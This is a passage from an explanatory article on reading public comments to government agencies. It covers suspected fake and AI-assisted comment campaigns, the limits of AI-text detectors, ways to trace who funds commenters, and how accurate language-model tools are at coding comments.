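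A Los Angeles Times investigation, also published in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company openly opposed the rules, but Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the emails.

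The district's staff then tried to check the names. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, they contacted 172 people and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent letters, and three said they knew nothing about them.

The three denials show that some letters probably went out without the named person's knowledge, but five replies are too few to estimate precisely how many. If the people who replied were a random sample of everyone named, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false letters would be about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random. People who are angry to find their name on a letter have more reason to answer. Others may have clicked on an advertisement, approved a letter and forgotten about it. Nobody would answer from an invented or abandoned address. Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, the false share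 among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

Estimating the share to within five percentage points would take about 385 replies, which means contacting more than 13,000 people at the district's response rate. Even then, the result could be badly off because most of them would not reply. The district would learn more by telephoning a few hundred randomly chosen people several times each. From the evidence it had, the district sensibly concluded that it could not judge the whole batch.

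Other suspicious details could have innocent explanations. Several messages in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address, which could happen if the platform sends mail for its users. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's staff had written. That looks like careless mass production, though a real person may have approved the email.

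The evidence of AI use is even weaker. The headline called the comments AI-generated, but the article said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI on these letters but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Clevinger had earlier told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. A response rate of about 4% could produce 20,000 genuine letters, so the emails' existence doesn't prove fraud.

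No prosecutor had opened a formal investigation by March 2026. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reported that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general for one that month. The Sierra Club supported the rules, so it has an interest in discrediting the emails. No result appears to be public. The proposals went back to a committee of the board.

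Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Chronicle found at least ten people whose names appeared without their consent on emails about air rules, sent through the platform Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails about a gas pipeline in which CiviClick was involved, and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. These cases make the denials in Southern California more believable, but they do not help estimate the total.

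### When each letter has its own wording

Exact matching, character similarity and shared word sequences all measure copied text, and a campaign that uses a language model to word every letter differently contains very little of it. Two such letters can make the same five points in the same order without sharing a ten-word phrase. Embeddings would still group them, but together with letters from people who reached the same view on their own. The absence of duplicates is therefore no longer fair evidence that a docket contains no large campaign.

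As the text of comments becomes less useful for detecting mass campaigns and false names, records of how the comments arrived become more useful. An agency can look for many comments submitted in the same second, many names using one address, and disposable email domains, all of which appeared in the FCC docket. Readers outside the agency see much less. For example, the record for the illustrator's letter in the AI Action Plan docket shows a date but no time or email address.

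Checks at the point of submission can help, but most don't verify identity. CAPTCHA tests, which ask visitors to prove that they are not software, would have slowed the 19-year-old's 7.7 million comments, but they don't stop a person from typing in someone else's name. ACUS distinguishes these tools from identity validation, which would make commenters prove who they are. Stricter checks would keep out people with good reasons for caution, such as an AI company's employee who wants to contradict the company's letter. New York's attorney general wanted CAPTCHA at a minimum, and also proposed requiring anyone who files comments on behalf of others to name themselves and everyone who helped. That requirement would address the money behind comments more directly than CAPTCHA.

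Detectors of AI-written text are the remaining tool, and the best of them have become much better. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and one free one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). The best commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on short passages, while the free one did far worse. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the detector, and the 2025 results may not hold for later language models. Neither study tested detectors on comments to agencies.

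Even a small error rate produces many false flags in a large docket. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 900 comments correctly and 90 wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 8% instead, it would flag 720 human-written comments, and nearly half of its flags would be false. The people wrongly flagged might include those who write formal English or learned English late, who already find it harder to take part.

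Even when the detector is correct, it cannot show whether the named person approved the letter or whether the letter's claims are true. An agency that threw out flagged comments could miss a valid objection and then lose in court for ignoring it.

### What the 2021 advice asks of agencies

ACUS advises agencies to flag comments they have identified as computer-generated, or store them separately, and to say in the docket that they have done so. It does not recommend throwing such comments out. If an agency relies on a comment it knows to be computer-generated or falsely attributed, ACUS says the final rule should disclose this. ACUS also recommends letting people who find their names on comments they did not send ask the agency to remove the comment or the name, even after the deadline. This would help only people who check the docket, and few of those named in the FCC docket are likely to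 have done so.

For mass comments, ACUS recommends a shared tool for finding duplicates. Agencies may post one example of identical letters if the reported total includes every copy. ACUS also suggests that organisers file one comment with many signatures, but in September 2026 regulations.gov dropped the question that let them report how many people had signed. Agencies can still count the signatures by opening the files.

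ACUS deliberately left open how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on each side.

### Who organises campaigns

Judge-Lord studied campaigns on federal rules from 2005 to 2020 and found that just 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80% of all public comments. Most of these organisations were public interest groups that lobby in the same coalitions, which suggests that the industry fronts in the FCC and air board cases are not typical. Most commenters supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed those under President Trump, which reflects the leanings of the groups that recruited them.

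Judge-Lord's explanation is that some groups gain more from public attention than others. A company that expects to do well in quiet technical discussions has little reason to involve the public, whereas an environmental group with many supporters and fewer lobbyists does. Even a campaign with no chance of winning helps such a group, because it pleases members and collects contact details for later campaigns. Companies tend to organise campaigns only in response to these, to show that they have public support too. "Astroturf", a paid campaign made to look spontaneous, was rare in Judge-Lord's data and appeared almost only in opposition to a large public interest campaign.

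*Where's the Spam?* (2019), by Balla and colleagues, examines more than 1,000 campaigns on Environmental Protection Agency rules from 2012 to 2016 and finds sponsors of every type. This is compatible with Judge-Lord's result, because the paper counts campaigns, however few people sign them, while Judge-Lord's 80% is a share of comments. Letters from regulated industries' campaigns were longer and more complex than letters from environmental groups' campaigns. For a reader looking for arguments, each industry letter may be worth more time, though its sponsor also has a more direct interest in the rule.

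Both studies end before language models made it easy to write thousands of different letters, and neither covers local boards like the one in Southern California. Astroturf campaigns are the hardest to attribute because their organisers try to hide the sponsor, so their true share is probably higher than the studies could detect. This kind of research also misses organisations that agree on a position without sharing any text.

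## Finding out who has money at stake

The name on a comment rarely shows who pays the writer. To find out, a reader has to search several sets of public records, each of which omits some financial ties.

### Six searches, in order

1. Record the name. Agencies can hide the organisation field on regulations.gov, so the next places to look are the letterhead and the signature. Tran and colleagues had a language model pull missing affiliations out of the text. It found 65% of the affiliations that human readers had marked, and 76% of its finds were right. The properties of a file sometimes reveal the real author. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, describe testimony that several nonprofits gave in 2019 in favour of a bailout for FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt Ohio utility. The file data showed that a lobbyist for the company had created all the documents. None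 of this catches an employee who writes as a private citizen, or a law firm that writes for clients it doesn't name.

2. Merge the different names of one organisation. Tran and colleagues treated a subsidiary as its parent, so a letter from DeepMind counts as Google's. The rule doesn't cover partial ownership. Google and Amazon both hold large stakes in Anthropic, but Anthropic would still count as a separate company.

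3. Assign an industry code. The federal NAICS system sorts organisations into 1,012 industries by their main activity. Tran and colleagues had a model look up each organisation and choose a code, and it was right for 84 of 100 test cases. They kept only the codes in which the model reported high confidence, which covered 953 of 1,582 organisations. A correct code still says little about a stake, because it describes what an organisation does and leaves out what a rule would do to it. An association of chipmakers and an association of film studios would share the code for business associations.

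4. Search the lobbying reports. Anyone who lobbies the federal government above a small threshold must report the client, the payment, the topic and the agencies contacted. The reports can show that a company was paying lobbyists to talk to the Commerce Department about AI in the months when it filed a comment. They don't give the company's position or divide the payment among agencies.

5. Search nonprofit tax filings, starting from the giver. US charities publish an annual return, Form 990, but most can leave out their donors' names. Foundations must list the grants they make, so a reader has to guess who the donor might be and look there. Gifts that a company makes directly, without a foundation, don't show up, and neither do large personal gifts from its executives. The returns also appear a year or more after the money moves.

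6. Check boards, donor lists and trade association membership. Tax returns name a charity's board, and many groups publish their members or donors. Membership shows who pays dues, but an association's letter may reflect only its most active members, and one company can belong to two associations that disagree.

Nobody can do all of these searches for 10,000 comments, so it makes sense to start with the organisations whose factual claims would change the decision. When the searches find nothing, it is more accurate to write "no tie found" than "no tie".

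### How the classes decide the result

After collecting names and links, an analyst sorts the commenters into classes, and a poor choice of classes can determine the result before anyone reads a comment. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), sorted the AI Action Plan comments into "Big Tech", "Small Tech" and "Civil Society". Big Tech meant 16 named companies. Small Tech meant all other technology companies plus venture capital firms. Civil Society covered everyone else, including private citizens, charities and universities, but also governments, all trade associations, and large companies outside the technology sector.

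The written instructions give JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte and Boeing as examples of civil society, but Lockheed Martin, which competes with Boeing for defence contracts, is on the Big Tech list. Nvidia is not on that list, so the rule, read literally, would classify the leading maker of AI chips as Small Tech.

Carvão and colleagues wanted to compare the technology industry with everybody else, so it made sense to put a bank in the second group. But they call that group "civil society", which is misleading. They conclude that civil society stresses trust and reducing risk, and most readers will take that to mean charities and citizens. Of the 45 letters they read closely, 20 are in the final civil society class, and nine of those came from companies or industry associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce. If those nine resemble the technology industry's letters, including them hides part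 of the gap between industry and the public. This matters less in the full docket, where private citizens probably far outnumber associations.

Two language models agreed on the class of about 99% of comments. That shows the rules are easy to follow, but clear rules can still put similar companies, such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, in different classes.

Sorting by stake gives quite different groups.

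| Commenter | Harvard class | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Big Tech | Pays the cost of rules on developers; may gain if smaller rivals can't afford them |
| JPMorgan Chase | Civil Society | Pays to comply with rules on automated decisions |
| Deloitte | Civil Society | Sells audits and advice, so gains work from mandatory audits |
| Boeing | Civil Society | Sells defence systems to the government |
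| Lockheed Martin | Big Tech | Sells defence systems to the government |
| Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group | Civil Society | Shares the stakes of the companies that fund it |
| Association of University Presses | Civil Society | Its members own copyrights and would gain from licence fees |
| A freelance illustrator | Civil Society | Loses commissions to image generators; would gain from licence fees |
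| Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group | Civil Society | Nothing direct; depends on its donors |

A commenter's stake depends on the issue. JPMorgan has a lot to lose from strict rules on automated lending and much less from a ruling on whether AI developers may train on novels. An analyst should therefore code each commenter separately for each issue, allow more than one stake, and note which outcome would benefit the commenter financially. This takes far more judgement than checking a list of 16 names, so two coders will disagree more often, but the resulting classes at least measure what the analyst wants to know.

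### Grants and the letters that follow them

The table's weakest entry is "depends on its donors", because a reader can rarely tell whether the donors matter. *Hall of Mirrors* is the most thorough attempt to find out, but it covers US federal rules in general, and its data end in 2016, before the large AI dockets.

Bertrand and colleagues start from the idea that officials believe a company more readily when a group with no obvious interest makes the same point. The group's agreement is weaker evidence if the company has given it a grant that officials don't know about. The economists identified the charitable foundations of 532 of 1,397 large US firms and used tax forms to find the foundations' grants. They then matched the firms and the grant recipients to comments on regulations.gov from 2003 to 2016, using software to find similar names and correcting the results by hand. This left 892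 firms and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

The economists compared letters using latent semantic analysis. This method counts the words in each letter, gives more weight to rare words, and compresses the counts so that it treats words that tend to occur together as related. Each letter becomes a list of numbers, and the economists scored the similarity of pairs of letters by cosine, as analysts do with embeddings. In the table, a "recent grant" is one from the year of the comment or the year before. Similarity results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the scores normally vary.

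| What they measured | What they compared it with | Difference with a recent grant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm and the nonprofit comment on the same rule | The same pair in other years | 76% more likely; 46% with stricter controls |
| Similarity of their two letters | Other pairs on the same rule | 4.7% of a standard deviation higher |
| Similarity of their two letters | The same pair without a recent grant | 6.1% of a standard deviation higher |
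| Similarity of the agency's final discussion to the firm's letter | Other firms on the same rule | 16% of a standard deviation higher |
| How often the agency names the firm | Other firms on the same rule | 33% more often |

The result on joint commenting is the strongest, and is based on 122 million combinations of firm, nonprofit and year. Joint comments are rare, so a 76% rise is an increase from about 18 pairs in 10,000 to about 31.

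The effects on wording are small. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 6.1% of a standard deviation moves a typical pair of letters from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, a change no reader could spot by comparing the two. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from just below zero to 13%. The economists scored how negative each letter was to check whether recipients were using the firm's vocabulary to argue against it. They found no sign of that, but they also found no sign that recipients had moved closer to the firm's attitude.

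The agency results also need care, because a final discussion can resemble a firm's letter even when the agency is rejecting the firm's argument at length. The 33% figure covers only agencies that habitually name firms. Across all agencies, the effect on citations was much smaller and not always statistically significant.

Comparing each firm-charity pair with itself over time rules out permanent explanations for joint commenting, such as a drug company and a patients' charity both caring about drug rules. Grants made the year after a comment didn't predict joint commenting, which makes a slow drift towards shared interests less likely. But a firm might see a rule coming, look for charities that already share its view, and give them money then. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", as opposed to "comments for sale", and their data can't fully separate the two. They point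 out that facilitation can also mislead an agency, because the agency doesn't know that a firm chose which sincere charities could afford to write.

Some cases do look like payment for comments. The Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, received $225,000 from Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The branch's director later said the money depended on supporting the utility's position. The St. Louis branch lost its grant from Peabody Coal after criticising coal in comments to the EPA. These cases are public because someone leaked or investigated them, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is.

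Most corporate giving probably has nothing to do with rules. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated. On that estimate, a grant alone is weak evidence of influence. The evidence is much stronger when the recipient soon afterward writes its first-ever letter on an unfamiliar subject. When AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to the FCC in support. The shelter had received AT&T money five months before the deal's announcement.

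### Groups that ask for the same thing in different words

Latent semantic analysis finds letters with similar vocabulary. It can miss two organisations that want the same change but describe it differently. Finding those requires reading the letters to see what change each organisation wants.

Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* combines software with hand-coding. The software groups form letters by shared ten-word phrases and keeps one copy of each, which reduced nearly 1.7 million comments on six Fish and Wildlife Service rules to 881 documents. Organisations that signed the same letter go into the same coalition. Human coders then read the documents, record what each organisation wants changed, and assign the remaining organisations to coalitions by their demands. The full sample has 6,171 documents from rules at 36 agencies.

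Members of the coalitions share demands but may have no financial interest in common. In one published extract, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, are in the same coalition against a 2020 Labor Department rule, though they may have opposed it for quite different reasons.

Rare demands are the most useful for finding links between commenters. Suppose 200 organisations file comments in an AI docket and 40% of them want federal law to override state AI laws. Even if they all decide independently, about 3,200 of the 19,900 possible pairs will share that demand. If only 1% ask for one particular rewording of a definition, about two pairs would share that request by chance. An analyst who finds ten such pairs has reason to look for a common trade association, funder or law firm. An innocent explanation to rule out first is that late commenters borrowed from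 early ones, since agencies often post letters as they arrive.

### Funding ties in AI advocacy

Groups funded by AI companies and groups funded by philanthropies worried about AI both wrote to the government about the AI Action Plan.

Two of the industry associations in the Harvard sample have ties to particular companies. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open AI development. The Chamber of Progress has Google and Amazon among its corporate partners, though it says partners have no vote or veto over its positions. In their final scheme, Carvão and colleagues classify both as civil society.

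Among philanthropically funded groups, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also sent recommendations. It opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which has long treated catastrophic AI risks as a priority. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a donor with a position on AI risk can have a commercial stake as well.

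These ties show who pays, but they don't show that a funder asked for a letter or saw a draft. Whether the funder is Google or a foundation, a reader can check how much of the group's budget it supplies, whether the group held its position before the money came, and whether the group has ever publicly opposed the funder. *Hall of Mirrors* could test the question of timing statistically because the same pairs of funders and groups commented on many rules over 14 years. There have been too few AI dockets for that, so a reader has to compare a group's earlier and later letters by hand.

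A coding scheme that records only known ties also makes groups that publish their donors look more compromised than groups that don't. Adding a column for "publishes its donors" is an easy way to correct for this.

### Rules on disclosure

Agencies could ask commenters about their financial interests. In 2013, ACUS advised agencies to require a conflict-of-interest statement with any scientific research that people submit to influence a decision, similar to the forms that medical journals use. The statement would also show whether the researchers were free to design the study, interpret the data and publish without the sponsor's approval. The advice covers computer science, so it would apply to an AI company's safety tests. It is limited to the natural sciences and allied fields, which seems to leave out economic studies of what a rule would cost. Agencies are free to ignore the advice.

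The same year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made a broader request. When it proposed limits on silica dust, which causes lung disease, it asked commenters to disclose their funding and their links to other interested organisations. *OSHA Asks Rule Commenters to Disclose Financial Backing* (2013), a note to clients from the law firm Parker Poe, describes this as OSHA's first such request and says it was voluntary.

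Sixteen Republican senators objected that OSHA might prejudge submissions, Scientific American reported. Pro Builder's *OSHA's funding disclosure requirement for silica rule comments draws ire* quoted a spokeswoman for Senator Lamar Alexander, who led the group, warning of a "chilling effect". Businesses also worried that OSHA would attack commenters' motives and neglect their arguments, according to Parker Poe.

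Supporters of disclosure reply that researchers already accept it elsewhere. The Society of Environmental Journalists pointed out that a growing number of journals require it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Conflict Disclosures for Regulatory Science* called OSHA's request a step in the right direction and recommended mandatory rules for new research.

A bill in Congress, the EXPERTS Act, would go further. Rep. Pramila Jayapal and Sen. Elizabeth Warren introduced it on November 19, 2025, and according to Tracy's *EXPERTS Act*, it is the Stop Corporate Capture Act under a new name. A summary from Warren's office says the earlier version would require anyone who submits a scientific, economic or technical study they funded to disclose the amount, the source, whether anyone could review or revise the work, and the researchers' financial ties to people the rule affects. Jayapal's office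 lists no Republican sponsors in *Jayapal, Warren Introduce Legislation to Curb Corporate Influence on Federal Regulation* (2025). GovInfo's *Experts Protect Effective Rules, Transparency, and Stability Act of 2025* (2025) records the House bill only as introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The bill has two gaps. Its disclosure duty, as its sponsors describe it, applies to studies, so a charity that takes a general grant and then files an ordinary letter, as in *Hall of Mirrors*, would have nothing to declare. The earlier version would also have opened research with a "specified corporate conflict of interest" to independent review, but a study funded by a philanthropy with strong views on AI risk might not qualify.

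The objection that disclosure chills speech is much stronger against naming donors than against naming a study's sponsor. Donors to an unpopular cause can face retaliation, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state their major donors' names. In 2025 OpenAI, then in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and asked about their funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was backing them, and some of the groups called the subpoenas intimidation. A company that submits its own study to change a federal rule has a much weaker claim to secrecy, and readers need to know who controlled the data.

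Disclosure makes it easier to dismiss a letter because of its source, which would be a mistake when readers can check the letter's argument. But readers who don't know the funder still guess, and they are likely to guess less accurately about some groups than others.

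## Sorting positions and arguments, by hand and by language model

Once a reader knows who wrote each letter and who pays them, they record what each letter asks for and why, which researchers call coding. One careful person with a spreadsheet can code 50 letters in a few days. For 10,000 letters, most researchers now use a language model, which is fast, but they still have to check how often it is wrong.

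### Coding by hand

Coders work from a codebook, a written list of categories with a rule for each. To write one, researchers read a sample of letters, note each request and argument, merge the ones that overlap, and keep reading until new letters contain no new requests or arguments. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) puts a normal sample at 100 to 200 responses.

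It helps to code what a commenter wants separately from the reasons, because allies may want the same thing for different reasons. Each rule in the codebook also needs examples of borderline cases. In the AI Action Plan docket, Google asked for federal law to override state laws affecting the most advanced models. According to Carvão and colleagues, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained about inconsistent rules from "all 50 states" and asked for a single standard. The codebook determines whether the Alliance's letter counts as a request to override state law, which affects the final tally.

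Two people then code the same letters without seeing each other's answers. Covering the letterhead is worth the trouble, since a coder who knows that a letter comes from Meta may read its argument less generously. Cohen's kappa measures how well the two coders agree after removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The table works through two invented cases. In the first, one coder says yes to 30% of letters and the other to 25%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes to 7.5% of letters and both would say no to 52.5%, so chance agreement is 60%.

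| | A common request | A rare objection |
|---|---|---|
| Letters both people coded | 200 | 200 |
| Both said yes | 40 | 4 |
| Only the first said yes | 20 | 4 |
| Only the second said yes | 10 | 4 |
| Both said no | 130 | 188 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 60% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The coders agreed on only 4 of the 12 letters that either of them flagged for the rare objection, so they did less well on it than they first seem to have. Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on rare categories, and the Department for Transport advises reporting raw agreement next to it. That harshness is useful in a docket, because a rare objection may be the one an agency has to answer. Kappa has no fixed pass mark. A value from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement on one common scale and "moderate" on a stricter one.

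In the next step, adjudication, the coders discuss each disagreement or a third person settles it. A disagreement often means that a rule was vague, so the coders rewrite the rule and test it on a new batch of letters, because they have already discussed the answers for the old batch. They should publish the kappa calculated before the discussion. Once kappa is acceptable on new letters, one coder can code the rest.

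### Coding with a language model

A model can apply the same codebook to every letter in a few hours. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe each step of such a system in unusual detail in *Traceable by Design*. They used it on responses to the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer-protection law that would cover manipulative web design and subscription traps, among other things. Between July and October 2025, the consultation drew 4,325 responses, of which 4,322 were usable.

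1. Extract the text. About 94% of the responses were short web forms. The other 259 were PDFs, which went through optical character recognition. Software then removed page headers, dropped garbled pages and split the rest into paragraphs. A formula scored each paragraph, adding points for length and letters and subtracting points for digits, and the system normally skipped low scorers.

2. Write the prompt. It listed seven topics from the consultation and let the model add a new label when none of them fitted. It told the model to return nothing for signatures, job titles and procedural text.

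3. Label each passage. The researchers used GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, which produced 15,368 topic labels. It returned nothing for about a third of the passages.

4. Attach a quotation. The model had to copy out the words that supported each label, which gave 20,951 quotations. Software compared them with the source text and matched 99.1%, leaving roughly 190 that the model may have altered or made up.

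5. Have people audit the labels. Bertaglia and colleagues left this step to future work.

About 11% of the labels fell outside the seven topics. They covered subjects that a fixed list would have missed, including age verification, the ownership of digital goods, and payment companies that refuse to process some sales. But the freedom to add labels also produced 1,458 different new ones, many of them near-synonyms, which the researchers merged into 224 topics.

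The quotations make checking much faster, because an auditor can compare a label with one sentence instead of reading the whole letter. But a match proves only that the words are in the letter, and they may not support the label. Human researchers also sometimes quote text that doesn't support their claim. Carvão and colleagues write that Amazon sees open AI models as a vulnerability, but the line they quote in support is about using AI for cyber defence and doesn't mention open models.

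A topic label also doesn't show the commenter's position. Someone who wants age checks and someone who opposes them would both be labeled "age verification". For a docket, the prompt would have to ask for the commenter's position as well, and models probably make more mistakes identifying positions than topics.

Bertaglia and colleagues found that their worst errors came from the first step, extracting the text. If the software reads a two-column PDF straight across, no prompt can repair the result. Their scoring formula also handled tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements badly. In an AI docket, a trade association is likely to put its cost estimates in a table and its requests in a list, so the system would be weakest on the passages an agency most needs.

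A proper audit of a language model's labels needs two samples. The first is a random sample of the labels, used to estimate what share are right. If people accept 270 of 300, precision is 90%, give or take about three points. The second is a sample of passages the model left unlabelled, used to find what it missed. Checking the second sample is more tedious, and many studies skip it. For both samples, the auditors should write down their own answer before they see the model's.

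### Two studies of the AI Action Plan comments

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort all 10,068 comments by type of institution and by "worldview". Each comment could have up to two of six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". They first ran the same prompt through OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews, so the researchers chose Gemini, which was cheaper, for the full set. They then added rules to the prompt for ambiguous cases and corrected a few mistakes by hand after the full run.

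Agreement between two models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models that follow the same prompt will repeat any mistake in it. In this case it is also weak evidence about the final labels, because the researchers compared the models before they revised the prompt. The final prompt told Gemini to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in the context of international competition. The White House had asked for comments under an executive order about American leadership in AI, so many companies would have used the phrase to be polite or tactical. A second model following that rule would probably have given the same letters the same doubtful label, so agreement between the two would not have exposed the problem.

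The 99% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because 97% of the 9,583 comments in the final data were in the "Civil Society" class. A program that gave every comment that label would have been right 97% of the time. If both models used the classes in about those proportions, 99% agreement gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.81, which is still good.

The scheme also had no category for people who want less AI or none. Carvão and colleagues describe the 463 comments left without a valid second worldview as deeply sceptical, with some calling for a halt to AI development. The model discarded another 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One example says that AI "has no place in the future of America". That doesn't help someone draft a plan, but it is a clear position, and leaving it out makes the docket look slightly more favourable to AI than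 it was.

The researchers also read 45 letters closely, all from organisations. The think tank IFP, which used AI to extract recommendations from the same docket, counted 9,313 of the 10,068 comments (about 93%) as coming from individuals, so the close reading left out the most common kind of letter. The paper also reports no comparison between people's labels and the model's, so readers can't tell from it how often the model was wrong.

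The close reading is still the more useful half of the paper, since a reader can check it against the letters.

| Who wrote | What they mostly wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta | Fast development and federal law that overrides state AI laws |
| Microsoft, IBM, Intel | Voluntary standards, testing and documentation |
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing for national security risks and tighter export controls |
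| Venture capital firms | The lightest rules of any group, with no state impact assessments and limited liability for developers |
| Smaller technology firms | Mixed: voluntary standards (Workday, ServiceNow), open models and data (Cloudflare, Snowflake), cyber defence (CrowdStrike) |
| Industry associations | One national, voluntary standard |
| Johnson & Johnson, PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase | Responsible use and shared or voluntary standards |
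| Civil-rights and digital-rights groups | Enforceable bias audits, public notice and ways to seek redress |

Several positions match the companies' business models, though each company may also believe what it wrote. Meta and IBM publish models that anyone can download, and both argued against restricting them. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, asked for export restrictions on some model weights, the files needed to run a model.

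Close reading turned up the same phrase in comments from ServiceNow, a software company, and Johnson & Johnson, which makes drugs and medical devices. Both asked for standards that are "voluntary—rather than compulsory". The phrase is too short for the ten-word method to detect, and the class scheme puts the two companies in different groups. They may share an adviser, or both may have copied the same public document.

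Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, studied the same docket using topic modelling instead of a codebook. The software finds words that tend to occur together and treats each cluster as a topic. They then compared how often different groups raised each topic. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development, which also dominates the final plan. Topic modelling does not identify who is for or against, but the results broadly fit the split that Carvão and colleagues found. Because the methods are so different, this agreement supports the split better than agreement from a second model following the same prompt would.

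### How accurate the British tools are

The British government has published more about the accuracy of its comment-reading tools than most governments have. Its Incubator for AI built Consult, and the Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute. In both tools, models read the responses and propose a list of themes, policy staff edit the list, and models then assign themes from it to each response.

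The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and the tool finds only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average F1 over all responses.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) judged Consult generally good at matching responses to themes in its first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. In a larger test, reported in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The table lists these results beside CAT's.

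| Test | How people produced the comparison | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, 11 past questions | Coded without seeing the tool's labels | 0.75 |
| CAT, 7 live questions | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.93 |
| Consult, Scotland | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.76 |
| Consult, benefits (70,738 responses) | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.82 |
| One person against another, benefits (17,000 responses) | Each corrected the tool's labels | 0.71 |

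CAT scored much higher when people could see its answers. The questions differed, which may explain some of the gap, but people who start from a plausible label also tend to keep it. Reviewers of the benefits responses spent a median of 19 seconds on each and changed nothing in 73% of cases. The blind score of 0.75 better indicates how such a tool performs by itself.

The Incubator's main finding was that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. The test's design makes this likely even if the tool is mediocre. Suppose two reviewers start from the tool's labels and each changes a quarter of them, mostly different ones. The tool then differs from each reviewer on a quarter of the labels, while the reviewers differ from each other on nearly half.

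A separate check on responses from an organised campaign gives more reason for doubt. Two people reviewed each response. Consult scored about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, and the two reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In a follow-up with a single reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. Staff may have revised the themes in between, but a jump that large suggests the score depends heavily on how reviewers work. The results look like a reason to repeat the test with blind reviewers, although the Incubator for AI called them "sufficiently encouraging".

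In its evaluation, Consult did equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities. The ranking of the main themes barely changed after human correction, which matters to a ministry that wants to report what most people talked about.

An American agency has to worry more about what a tool misses. Reviewers added 19,047 themes that Consult had left out and removed 6,498 that it had wrongly assigned. They also marked 4.5% of responses, about 3,200, as making a substantive point that was not on the list of themes. The Incubator took that low share as a sign that the list was complete enough. In a US rulemaking, those 3,200 responses would be the first place to look for an objection that the agency must answer.

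CAT's first stage has the same weakness. Without human help, it found about 75% of the themes that people had found. Errors at that stage carry over, because a model can't assign a theme that isn't on the list. The Department for Transport cites an earlier experiment in which a model both wrote the themes and assigned them, and the best F1 was 0.45. The Department therefore asks staff to focus on checking the themes, and prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

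### Which arguments models expect

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the work of 44 US agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used models to break them into 13.6 million claims. The arguments vary widely by type of commenter. The main theme is economic in 63% of industry claims and legal in 67% of law firms' claims. Labour unions write most often about safety, and individuals most often about the environment and health.

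Spangher and colleagues then turned the collection into a benchmark. For 558 dockets, they gave models the proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. The models were good at sounding like commenters and touched on 78% to 99% of each proposal's provisions, while human commenters together addressed 46%. But only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a point any person had made.

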